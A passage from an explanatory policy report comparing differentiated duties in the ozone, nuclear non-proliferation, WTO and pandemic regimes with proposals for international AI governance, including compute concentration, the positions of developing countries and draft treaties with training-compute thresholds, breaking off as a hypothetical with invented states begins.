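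Developing countries have largely kept to their later deadlines. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA, 2025), a campaign group, reports that the 147 Article 5 countries are ahead of schedule in phasing out HCFCs, a less damaging replacement for CFCs. But it worries that they have produced more HCFCs than they consumed every year since 2014. This surplus could supply illegal trade, though it does not prove that any took place.

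Countries' own reports are not always reliable. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after the discovery. Reported emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas created as a by-product of making other chemicals, also do not match measurements of the air. At their November 2026 meeting, governments asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily.

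Ozone was an easier problem than climate change, so these results should not be credited to differentiation alone. Only about two dozen companies made CFCs, whereas almost every business and household uses energy from fossil fuels. The Ozone Secretariat notes that substitutes existed for many uses of HFCs, so limits on production and consumption suited them better than the climate treaties' approach to emissions. Substitutes also existed for many uses of CFCs.

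The United States also had a strong reason to act alone. In the 1980s its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that controlling the chemicals would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country acted. No comparable calculation persuaded the Senate to accept Kyoto. Rich countries that expect to gain this much can wait ten years for poor countries to act and pay those countries' costs.

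### Two classes of nuclear state

The NPT reverses the usual pattern by giving the most powerful states the lighter duties. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met this test. India, which exploded its first device in 1974, was too late. Changing the date would require an amendment, which any of the five could block.

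Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, all members except the five nuclear-weapon states gave up nuclear weapons and had to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the nuclear material in their civilian programmes. The treaty does not require such checks in those five states. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information. Some proposals for AI agreements imitate this offer. Article VI requires every party to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline.

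Some governments disliked the deal from the start. When the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty in 1968, 21 countries abstained, including India, Brazil and Argentina, according to a list published by the IAEA. France also abstained, although the treaty would let it keep its nuclear weapons. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, which gave non-nuclear states some leverage. They lost most of that leverage in 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely without setting a date for disarmament.

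Non-nuclear states have since complained that only their half of the bargain is enforced. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* argues that pressure for restraint falls mainly on countries such as Iran, while all the nuclear-armed states modernise their arsenals. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Non-nuclear states also object to a 2008 decision by the main exporters of nuclear technology to trade with India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had kept its weapons. The decision gave India much of what other countries had given up nuclear weapons to get.

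In May 2026 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's five-yearly review conference failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. The immediate cause was a statement that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). Iran rejected it and wanted the document to condemn American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites that were under IAEA safeguards. The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about much else but worked together to delete specific commitments on disarmament. The UN's disarmament chief warned them not to assume that other countries would keep their own promises regardless, according to *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (UN News, 2026).

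The five also disagree about how to divide the work of disarmament among themselves. At the conference, China refused to join arms control talks that the United States had proposed, and accused it of shifting onto others the "special and primary responsibilities" of the country with the largest arsenal. China makes a similar argument about climate change.

Despite these grievances, nuclear weapons have spread much less than people feared. NTI's *Risky Business* credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states, and there are now nine. American protection also helped, because it gave countries such as Germany and Japan less need for their own bombs. The treaty did not stop the most determined states from getting nuclear weapons. University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty heading toward its twilight years?*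 lists India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan as the only countries outside the treaty, and all but South Sudan have nuclear weapons.

Most non-nuclear members still support the treaty. In 2026 a large majority were ready to accept a final document that watered down their demands, according to the European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York*. They probably stay mainly because they do not want their neighbours to build nuclear weapons. An unequal treaty can survive broken promises if its members still gain from one another's restraint. But broken promises do harm, because the more members resent the deal, the harder it becomes to tighten inspections or punish cheating.

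### Members that declare themselves developing

The WTO does not define "developing country". Members declare their own status, and about two-thirds claim to be developing. That status gives them access to "special and differential treatment", which includes longer deadlines, looser limits on tariffs and subsidies, and technical help. Other members can challenge their use of particular benefits.

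The least developed countries are an exception, because the WTO follows a UN list with thresholds for income, health, education and economic vulnerability. Countries can leave this list, as Laos did on 24 November 2026, according to the WTO (2026). WTO members discussed the support available to countries as they leave.

Letting WTO members declare themselves developing countries avoids a dispute over each country's status, but members still argue over who should get special treatment whenever they negotiate new rules. In 2019 the United States proposed ending special treatment in future deals for members of the OECD or the G20, high-income countries, and any country with at least 0.5% of world goods trade. Members did not adopt the proposal, but Brazil and South Korea said under American pressure that they would stop claiming special treatment in new negotiations.

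China did the same in September 2025, when Premier Li Qiang announced that it would not seek special treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. It kept its status as a developing country and the benefits it already had. China gave up less than it might seem, because it had joined in 2001 on individually negotiated terms. For example, it had agreed to cap some farm subsidies at 8.5% of the value of production, between the usual caps of 5% for developed countries and 10% for developing ones.

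China still opposes a general test for deciding which countries qualify for special treatment. In September 2026 its WTO ambassador, Li Yongjie, rejected the use of "objective criteria" for this purpose, according to *中方世贸组织改革提案关于发展的建议获成员积极回应* (Jiao, 2026), an article from the state news agency Xinhua. Brazil, India and the African Group agreed that simple numbers could not capture countries' needs. The European Union and Japan welcomed China's ideas on assessing those needs, but that does not mean they agreed to drop criteria.

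The state-run Global Times warned in *The 'developed country' label is actually a trap* (2026) that the label could bring China obligations beyond its stage of development and divide it from other developing countries. China was therefore willing to give up a benefit in trade talks while keeping its developing country status, which it also uses in other negotiations.

WTO members have had more success when they differentiate one duty at a time. Under the Trade Facilitation Agreement of 2013, which simplifies customs procedures, each developing country sorts the rules into those it can apply at once, those it needs more time to apply, and those it needs both time and help to apply. A country might publish its customs fees immediately but ask for five years and some training to set up electronic payment. This works well for customs reform, which mostly benefits the country that does it. A government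 would have more reason to exaggerate its difficulties if the duty were burdensome and the benefits went to others.

Recent talks have also focused on particular rules. In 2026 members adopted decisions on product standards and on technology transfer to the least developed countries, according to the WTO's *Members consider pragmatic approaches to talks on special and differential treatment* (2026). In November they turned to proposals on import restrictions and customs valuation.

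### Samples in exchange for vaccines

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratories. It objected that foreign companies could use the samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The dispute led in 2011 to a WHO framework that linked the sharing of influenza viruses to a share of the resulting products. The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO member states adopted on 20 May 2025, would apply a similar exchange to other dangerous pathogens.

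Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. In a pandemic, manufacturers that joined the system would make 20% of their vaccines, medicines and tests for the disease available to the WHO, at least half as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute them according to risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries. This requires no permanent list of countries, and a country's claim can change from one emergency to the next.

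A laboratory can publish a pathogen's genetic sequence within days, but a vaccine takes months to develop and produce. Countries that share sequences early therefore have to trust companies to deliver doses later, when rich governments will also want them. For this reason, many developing countries want contracts that bind companies in advance.

Governments left the details to an annex, which they failed to finish by May 2026, so they gave themselves another year (Buder 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). In July the African Group and the EU presented rival designs. Both include a network of laboratories and legally binding contracts, but they differ on where to keep samples and data, who may use them on what terms, and when users start to owe something in return. Governments also disagree on whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum requirements,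 with the WHO negotiating the rest with each manufacturer. Complete contracts would give poor countries more certainty, but demanding terms could discourage companies from joining, including the vaccine makers the system needs.

Talks in September were calm but produced no consensus, even on how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*. After another round in November, governments repeated their aim of finishing in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Countries cannot sign the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement will then need 60 ratifications to take effect. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left the WHO in January 2026, but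 American companies could still choose to sign contracts under the new system.

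## What divides states over AI, and what does each side ask for?

Companies in the United States and China train nearly all frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most other countries cannot build such models, and many lack the computers to run them. At the UN, developing countries mainly ask for help closing this gap. Campaigners also want governments to adopt common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) as a principle of AI governance, but the main bloc of developing countries has not made that demand.

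### Where the capability is

Compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models, is much more concentrated than past emissions of carbon dioxide:

| | United States | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in the 500 largest AI supercomputers | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | 83% | 4% | 13% |
| Visits to the main chatbot websites, August 2025 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
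| Carbon dioxide emitted up to 2023 | 24% | 15% | 61% |

The compute shares are approximate and come from the first report of a UN scientific panel on AI, as cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The investment shares are based on Stanford University figures cited in *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai. These shares understate China's effort because they leave out public money. Chinese state-backed schemes gave AI companies about $210 billion over a decade, according to the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (UNCTAD, 2025). The website figures come from the think tank RAND, as reported in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026). They don't count people who download Chinese models and run them on their own machines.

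Counts of data centres are a poorer guide. Cai and Guan cite one that found 4,438 in the United States, about 500 each in Germany and Britain, 369 in China and about 260 in all of Africa. Germany ranks ahead of China because the count includes data centres of every size and purpose. For most countries, it is more useful to know whether anyone can rent AI chips there at all. In 2025 researchers at Oxford University found that the largest cloud companies offered AI chips in only 32 countries, which left more than 150 with none. The researchers did not count private or government machines, so some of those countries may have had a few.

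The chips come from even fewer places. UNCTAD reports that Nvidia, an American company, had 90% of the market for the main type of AI chip in late 2024, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips.

This distribution does not match the climate treaties' division between developed and developing countries. Portugal and Greece are in both annexes of the 1992 climate convention but have no frontier AI companies. China has several and still calls itself a developing country. If governments reused the 1992 lists for AI, Portugal would have heavier duties than China.

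### How developing countries differ

Developing countries are also far apart from one another. More than 95% of people use the internet in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, compared with about 41% in Nigeria and 32% in Rwanda. Cai and Guan sort these countries by what they can do and what they want from AI rules. Capability covers infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulation. They treat it as the more important factor because it limits the policies a government can realistically choose. They arrive at four types:

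- **Development-first** countries include most members of the African Union. They want AI mainly for health, education and farming.
- **Rule-balancing** countries are the members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc. They use flexible, non-binding guidelines to avoid choosing between American, European and Chinese rules.
- **Sovereignty-shaping** countries, such as India, Brazil, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, have enough money or a large enough market to pursue their own technology and influence the rules.
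- **External-embedding** countries, such as the small states of the Pacific and Caribbean, rely on rules drafted by UNESCO or regional organisations.

The types are rough. ASEAN includes both Singapore and Laos, though Singapore has more in common with the UAE than with Laos. But the study makes a good case that developing countries will not act as a single bloc. The more capable ones want competitive industries and a say in technical standards, while the others want electricity, computers and money. Cai and Guan instead expect loose cooperation on particular subjects, such as affordable compute or data in local languages.

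The study also treats China as one of three outside powers, along with the United States and the European Union, whose rules and products shape these countries' choices. This is notable because the study comes from a Chinese university and Chinese diplomats still negotiate alongside the G77.

### The demand for CBDR

The clearest demand for CBDR comes from the Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of 45 civil society organisations from developing countries. In its May 2026 submission to the UN, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Forum asked governments to recognise the principle as a "ground norm for international AI governance". Its reasons were international solidarity and the need to redress the lasting effects of "extractivism" in the digital economy, which it believes fall mostly on the South.

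The coalition explained what it means by extractivism in a July joint statement with the Global South Alliance, a network of 26 more organisations. People in developing countries are poorly paid to label data for AI models, and their countries supply minerals, land, energy and water, but the profits go elsewhere. Rules on trade, tax and patents help keep the profits there. The two groups want global commitments to fund locally run AI in the South, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*.

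This argument resembles Shue's case for making industrial countries pay for warming, since it relies on both past harm and the benefits gained from it. But the amount owed is harder to calculate. Scientists can estimate how many tonnes of carbon dioxide each country has emitted, and a tonne does the same harm wherever it comes from. Nobody has a comparable measure for underpaid data work or lost tax revenue. The argument also supports compensation better than it supports heavier safety duties. Capability is a simpler reason for those duties, because a government can require safety tests only from companies it has authority over.

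The campaigners also have to decide how to treat China. Lean says they propose differentiated responsibilities for developed and developing countries. As a developing country, China would then have lighter obligations than Canada, even though one complaint in the joint statement is that "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations" dominate AI.

The coalition asks for binding standards in place of companies' voluntary promises, a precautionary approach to new systems and a moratorium on high-risk uses. It does not want poor countries exempted from safety rules. Its version of CBDR is therefore mostly about who should give and receive support, unlike Kyoto's, which exempted developing countries from emission targets.

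### What developing countries' organisations request

The G77 and China made a milder request. In January 2026 the G77 called for money, training and technology transfer "in particular from developed to developing countries", which is close to the language of the climate convention. But when Uruguay spoke for the bloc at a UN meeting in July, the statement did not mention developed countries. G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and makes four requests:

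- permanent support for building skills and institutions, including technology transfer;
- "innovative voluntary financing options";
- annual UN talks on AI that lead to practical projects; and
- better coordination among UN bodies.

The word "voluntary" is a large concession compared with the climate treaties, under which developed countries "shall provide" money. The July statement also calls for respect for "national circumstances", a phrase also used in the Paris Agreement, but uses it to defend each government's freedom to choose its own policies.

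None of the bloc's three statements to the UN talks in 2026 mentions CBDR. One reason may be that a principle that takes account of capability would give China heavier duties than any other member. The bloc may also have wanted to avoid a fight over the phrase with the United States, whose diplomats had spent years trying to weaken it in the climate talks.

In May, the G77 also said that measures restricting flows of technology could widen the gap and "must be carefully examined". It named no country, but American limits on chip exports are the obvious example. Those limits mainly affect China, the bloc's most capable member, which shares this position with the poorest members for different reasons.

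The South Centre, a research organisation set up by developing countries, made stronger demands in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It asked governments to make technology transfer mandatory, set up a global fund for AI and treat the data used to train models as a sovereign resource. It also wanted developing countries to help write safety standards, and national rules to be compatible rather than identical. The statement comes close to the language of CBDR by calling AI governance a "shared responsibility" and the effects of AI "differentiated", but it does not call responsibilities differentiated.

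UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, is more concerned with who takes part. Its 2025 report cites a UN finding that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, took part in none of seven major international AI initiatives, which included the OECD and G20 AI principles and the first two AI safety summits. UNCTAD suggests a shared computing facility modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and rules that would eventually require companies to disclose how their AI systems work.

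It also proposes a centre for AI skills and technology transfer, modelled on the UN's Climate Technology Centre. The model is discouraging because the climate centre's projects are small. An AI centre of that scale could help a ministry write a data protection law, but it could not buy many chips.

### China and India

China presents itself as developing countries' main partner in AI. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, told the UN meeting in July that talks should focus on building capacity, with the UN as the "main channel", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides. This definition suits China, whose companies sell cloud services across Asia and Africa and face American pressure on their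 customers.

China also wants its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025 and which would probably be based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (Karim, 2026) reports that China is also among more than 20 countries that have agreed to contribute to a UN network for AI training. As in climate finance, China is willing to help other developing countries but has not accepted a duty to do so.

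The first global AI summit, held in Britain in 2023, was about safety. India changed the subject when it hosted the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, the first in a developing country. The summit's official themes were "people, planet and progress", and a South Centre policy brief describes its aim as sharing the benefits of AI fairly with all of humanity. By March, 92 countries had signed the resulting declaration, which covers access to AI resources, skills, science and energy use as well as security.

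The declaration is not binding. It takes note of a voluntary charter on spreading access to AI and several voluntary platforms for sharing tools and research. AI companies separately promised to help governments understand how people use AI and to test models in more languages. The second promise could be useful in a country with as many languages as India, but neither gives anyone more compute. The summit got many more governments to sign a text on AI than earlier initiatives had, but only by asking very little of them.

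### The United States and the European Union

The American government prefers partnerships with chosen countries to obligations towards all of them. According to Tanner and colleagues, Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, represented it at the UN meeting in July and stressed AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. At home, an executive order of June 2026 lets companies voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a new frontier model before release, and expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

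The American alternative to UN talks is Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI equipment. It had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit, including Argentina, Chile and El Salvador. At the summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. A developing country can gain from such an arrangement if it has minerals or a useful port, as Panama does, but one with nothing to offer the supply chain has no claim to help.

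A state that joins one side's group may still work with the other. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June, and its president attended China's AI conference three weeks later, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). Cai and Guan find that working with more than one side is common. A government may copy European data law, rent American cloud services and accept Chinese help with its networks.

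The European Union puts more weight on rules. Its representative in Geneva, Roberto Viola, called for an independent scientific basis for policy and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU also wants AI governance to rest on international human rights law. Its AI Act sets the same requirements for foreign companies that sell in Europe, whatever their home country's income. Cai and Guan accept that the act gives governments with few experts a ready-made model, but they worry that poorer countries will pay the costs of compliance before they have an industry to regulate. The EU has also postponed its own rules for high-risk systems by 16 months, which makes it harder for the EU to urge others to adopt such rules quickly.

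### The first Global Dialogue

Governments brought these positions to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The UN General Assembly had created the annual meeting by consensus in August 2025. That consensus did not extend to the members of the accompanying scientific panel, whom the Assembly approved in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States against.

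The preparations had already shown a division over priorities. Among the groups that contributed to the more than 1,500 written submissions, only governments ranked building capacity first, while most others put safety first. Governments also differed over human rights. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on an international law blog, found no reference to them in the statements of the G77, Turkey or Japan, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay mentioned them. Uruguay had also delivered the G77's statement, which left out this principle even though Uruguay supported it in its own.

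The Dialogue's main product was a summary by its two chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where they saw agreement emerging:

- AI could help development if countries build capacity as well as gain access.
- Gaps in compute, data and skills affect which countries can develop and govern AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
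- Governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage.
- No government or company can govern AI alone.

The second of these describes a problem and recommends investment but doesn't say who should pay, whereas the climate convention's article on finance names the countries that must. The 2024 UN resolutions on AI don't assign the cost either. They link AI to development and call for help with building capacity, but Cai and Guan note that they are not binding. None of the main UN texts on AI appears to adopt CBDR.

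According to EJIL: Talk!, universal access to AI is the one theme on which the Dialogue might produce real commitments, because it came up repeatedly and fits the UN's work on development. The statements contained much less about where governments could deal with threats to peace and security. The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised any later ones.

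### Two initiatives in November

Two attempts to move faster followed in November. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

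Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on all countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). In July he had told the conference in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). He will leave office before the deadline. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that he is stepping down after ten years, so much depends on whether his successor cares as much about AI.

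### Should safety rules wait for agreement on development?

Many people who worry about dangerous AI think safety rules should come first. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by GCSP, a security institute in Geneva, argues for narrow rules against four extreme risks: cyberattacks on vital systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control. The United States, China, the EU, South Korea and the UAE are already adopting or considering similar measures, such as testing models before release. The article argues that aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance also began with narrow, practical steps and broader institutions came later.

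The concentration of compute supports this argument. Kyoto's first targets covered 18% of world emissions, whereas an agreement between the United States and China alone would cover about 90% of the compute in the largest AI supercomputers. Delay could also be harmful. The UN panel reported that AI agents' capacity to carry out software tasks was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow three- to eightfold during a year of negotiations.

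Developing countries reply that they will not accept rules made without them. In its May statement, the G77 called any approach that excludes most of the world's population "neither sustainable nor acceptable". Tshilidzi Marwala, the head of the United Nations University, similarly argues in *The Future of AI Is Everyone's Responsibility* that "a technology that transforms humanity cannot be governed by only a fraction of humanity". A narrow agreement might also leave out what matters most to poorer countries. Cai and Guan think that for many of them, crop warnings and public health are more pressing than catastrophic risks from frontier models.

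The consent of other countries matters more when a rule restricts them. If the United States and China require their own companies to test new models, Kenya gives up nothing and becomes a little safer. If they also agree to keep advanced chips or models away from other countries, Kenya loses access without having agreed to it. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists and other rogue actors. Few governments would object to that aim, but many would want to help decide who counts as a rogue actor.

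Disease surveillance is also a weaker precedent than the article suggests. Indonesia's refusal to share bird flu samples showed that narrow technical cooperation can break down when a country whose help is needed decides the terms are unfair. AI rules may need similar help, for example from countries outside an agreement if companies move their data centres there.

The ozone treaty offers a way to act quickly and still win developing countries' consent. States agreed on its first controls three years before they created a fund for those countries, but China and India might never have joined without the money.

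Developing countries' demands have not held up safety rules so far. Only six governments had to agree on the Paris Call, and it made no promises about development, yet it set no limits on risk. The United States, which has most of the compute, did not sign even that, and its executive order rules out mandatory licensing.

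## How could duties be graded in an AI agreement?

A climate treaty can exempt small emitters because their emissions do little damage. Some advocates of an AI agreement think that a single training run in any country could be catastrophic. If they are right, an agreement cannot safely exempt anyone from its main prohibition. Governments could still vary the other duties by country, including who pays, who reports and how soon each state must comply.

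### How far the comparison with climate holds

Annex I countries' share of world emissions took almost twenty years to fall from two-thirds to below half. A list of frontier states could go out of date much sooner. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

The lag can be shorter still for countries that only want to use AI, because anyone can download and run an open-weight model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as near the state of the art in August 2025.

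A country that downloads such a model can use nearly current AI, but it doesn't get the chips or engineers needed to train the next model. Catching up in training takes longer. Scher and three colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to kill everyone.

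According to a 2024 estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year as methods improve. At that rate, matching a model's capability five years later would take 1/243 of the compute. A state could therefore become able to train a dangerous model without buying more chips.

Historical responsibility has only a weak counterpart in AI. Carbon dioxide emitted in 1900 still warms the planet, but a model trained in 2020 adds little to the danger of one trained today. Published models do have a lasting effect, because nobody can recall the copies. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, according to Scher and colleagues, and had published the weights of many of them. But holding countries responsible for those releases would be perverse. It would penalize the companies that share their models and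 spare those that do not, even though open release gives poorer countries some of the best AI they can get.

The argument that beneficiaries should pay applies better to AI. If an agreement capped training now, the United States and China would keep models that nobody else could then build. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave a similar advantage to states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. This advantage is a reason for frontier states to share access to their models or pay for inspections, but not a reason to let other states train dangerous models.

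A ban on large training runs would also take a future option away from states without frontier AI, though most of them do no such training now. In Berlin in 1995, by contrast, developing countries refused to limit emissions that they already produced and expected to increase. The option to train frontier models is worth almost nothing to Laos and possibly a great deal to India or the United Arab Emirates. Parties to the climate convention could compare the cost of a wind farm with that of a coal plant, but there is no similar way to calculate what India would lose by never training a frontier model.

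### The MIRI draft

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets the same limits for every party, measured by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run:

- Above 10^24, training is banned.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a run needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10^22, nobody needs permission.
- For models that already exist, further training is banned above 10^23.

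The ceiling of 10^24 operations is low, at about a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Any larger group of chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days.

Scher and colleagues want no exceptions because they think the creation of superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once", whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty could survive a few states building bombs outside it. They would also ban research that makes training more efficient, because it could let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

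The agreement would set equal limits but give the United States and China more control than other states. They would be the only initial members of the Executive Council that runs it, and each could veto decisions. A university in Nairobi would need signatures from both an American and a Chinese inspector to train a model using 10^23 operations. A country would need both governments' consent to get equipment for making AI chips. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects where the power lies and keeps the agreement quick to change. In return, the council's members would pay its regular budget, so a poor country would owe no dues.

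MIRI's approach does not depend on this arrangement. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the draft, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits but a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto, and all the parties elect the other ten members. Training runs need approval from an international agency, but may go ahead if it does not reply or ask for more time within 30 days. All parties pay dues on a scale derived from the UN's.

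The second version would be easier for developing countries to accept, since they would help choose the people who limit them. It would be harder for the United States and China to accept, since either could be outvoted on what its own companies may train.

### Three less restrictive proposals

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty that would set one compute threshold for all countries. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would examine every model above it. The state responsible for a model would have to pause its development only if the institutes judged the model too dangerous. The treaty could work only if the United States and China joined.

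Scholefield and colleagues leave the threshold to the institutes. The earlier proposals they review set it between 10^21 and 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. At the estimated rate of progress, training methods would take more than eight years to improve that much, so the choice of threshold would matter at least as much as the principle.

A state without frontier AI would have few models to test under this treaty, but it would still have to make cloud companies report how much compute their customers use and check who those customers are. It would also have little say in the threshold. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, only Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, all of them rich, had a safety institute or something similar. They mention a proposal for regional institutes to support states without one, but this would give those states more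 say only if the regional institutes could vote on the threshold.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) is the only one of these proposals to cite CBDR as a model. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University jointly led the project, and most of the contributors are Chinese. The paper argues that developing countries bear heavy compliance costs but have hardly any influence on decisions. It proposes sharing responsibility according to each country's development level, technological capacity and "governance foundation". Leading developers would assess and manage the risks of frontier models, while the people affected would keep a right to supervise them.

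The recommendation does not explain how to measure these three criteria or what to do when they conflict. They conflict most for China, which has middling income and very advanced technology. China would have heavy duties based on its technology, but it could cite its level of development to argue for lighter ones. The principle caused the same difficulty in the climate talks.

In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) of New York University's Center on International Cooperation suggest a framework instrument with six annexes. These are divided by subject, whereas the climate convention's annexes list countries. Annex I would set common tests for frontier models and thresholds for disclosing information about them. Annex III would widen access to compute and data, with a voluntary trust fund or credit scheme. Annex IV would set minimum standards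 for governments' own use of AI.

This design lets governments differentiate duties one subject at a time, as they did in Paris. The testing rules would mostly affect American and Chinese companies, although the text would not name either country. The rules for public services would affect everyone, and a poor state that buys AI for its welfare office might find them harder to follow than a rich one. The trust fund is the weak part because states without frontier AI would have duties under Annex IV, but no one would have to finance Annex III.

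Camelli and de Mooij want the UN's Global Dialogue to turn this plan into a negotiated text within two years. But the Dialogue is a forum for discussion, so governments would have to give it a new mandate or negotiate somewhere else.

### Four rules for sorting states

A fixed list of states is the simplest rule. Governments could name the United States and China today with few objections, and everyone would know who had which duties. But the list would need a procedure for adding states, and the states added would have to agree to that procedure in advance.

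Under a threshold, a country graduates to the heavier duties automatically when one of its companies crosses the line, and nobody has to agree that it has become a frontier state. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) used such a test in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* to choose which places to study. They counted a place as hosting a frontier developer only if a company based there had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in a 2025 California law. France and Canada fell below it, although Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose models.

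By that test France would have lighter duties than China, the reverse of the climate convention. This makes sense if the duty is to control dangerous training. But Schwab and colleagues had to rely on outsiders' estimates of how much compute each company had used, so a treaty would need inspectors to check. It would also have to decide which state is responsible when a French company trains a model in a data centre in Norway.

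Governments could instead set the threshold by what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer this, but say nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Models can be tested after training, but Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a test question can significantly change a model's score, so two laboratories might put the same model on different sides of the threshold.

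Under self-declaration, which the World Trade Organization uses, each government would decide for itself whether it was a frontier state. Many governments like to call themselves AI powers, so they might be less reluctant to accept this label than "developed country". They would probably become more reluctant if the label meant accepting foreign inspectors.

The last option is to give every state the same duties with different deadlines, as the ozone treaty did. This avoids a permanent exemption, but the right length of delay depends on how fast the technology spreads.

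### Five years in four invented states

Suppose four states, Dovia, Estrel, Fenna and Garra, sign an agreement in year 0. Any state it binds must get outside approval before its companies train a model with a certain dangerous ability. In year 0, training such a model takes 243 units of compute, where one unit is 10^24 operations. Each year after that, training one takes a third as much compute as the year before.

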